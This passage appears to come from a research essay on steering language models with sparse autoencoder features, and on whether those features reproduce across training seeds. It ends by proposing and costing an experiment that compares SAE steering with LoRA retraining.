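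Braun found that steering was more reliable when the examples used to compute the direction agreed with one another. Suppose two pairs of examples give the activation differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but their similarity to it is only 0.45. The steering direction is therefore the same in both cases, but in the second it represents neither pair well. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along the direction. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

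The experiments also show that dissimilar directions can work about equally well. Braun compared seven ways of wording the prompts used to compute each direction. Directions for the same behaviour had similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were close. This weakens the case for judging reproducibility by cosine similarity, since two SAEs might steer towards a concept equally well even if their features for it don't match.

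These directions come from differences between activations, so the percentages may not apply to SAE features. However, adding an SAE feature also pushes the activations the same way on every prompt, and with the Eiffel Tower feature, the same strength worked for one question and failed on another. If two SAEs each steer successfully on 70% of prompts, they could succeed on the same prompts, or their results could differ on as many as 60% of prompts, and their average scores would be the same either way.

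### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested steering a language model towards the same concepts with SAEs that differ only in their seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar test in an anonymous paper under review, which compares ways of matching features between seeds by removing or substituting the features.

The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train five SAEs on the same activations from one layer, changing only the starting weights. They would choose perhaps 50 concepts in advance from an outside source, such as forum tags, because labels taken from one of the SAEs would favour that SAE. For each concept, they would pick a feature from the first SAE and steer with it and with its closest match in each of the other four. They would then repeat the search separately in each SAE, without looking at the earlier choices. Steering with the matches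 would show whether individual features carry over between SAEs. The separate searches would show whether a developer who has lost the old SAE can recover the behaviour, which matters more in practice.

Several comparisons would help interpret the results. Repeating the search in the same SAE with different prompts would show how much variation comes from the selection and the judge. This is essential because, with 50 test prompts and a success rate near 50%, two equally good SAEs would often differ by 10 percentage points by chance. Shuffling the matches, as in Li's test, would show how often steering appears to work with the wrong feature. Training LoRA adapters for the same concepts from five seeds would allow a comparison with retraining. The researchers should also record which prompts succeed.

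If separate searches worked equally well in all five SAEs, instability would mainly inconvenience people who keep lists of features. If some concepts worked in only one or two SAEs, the developer would need to save the SAE carefully or train several. It would also be useful to repeat the test with pooled or aligned SAEs, to see whether more reproducible features make steering more reproducible.

The five SAEs would cost about $104 at the prices used for the 12-hour example. Testing one feature per concept in each SAE, at the pace of Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, would add about $360 for computation and $140 for ratings. Another 250 LoRA runs would add about $170. Even with a repeat search in one SAE and some extra test prompts, the main comparison between steering and retraining should cost less than $1,000.
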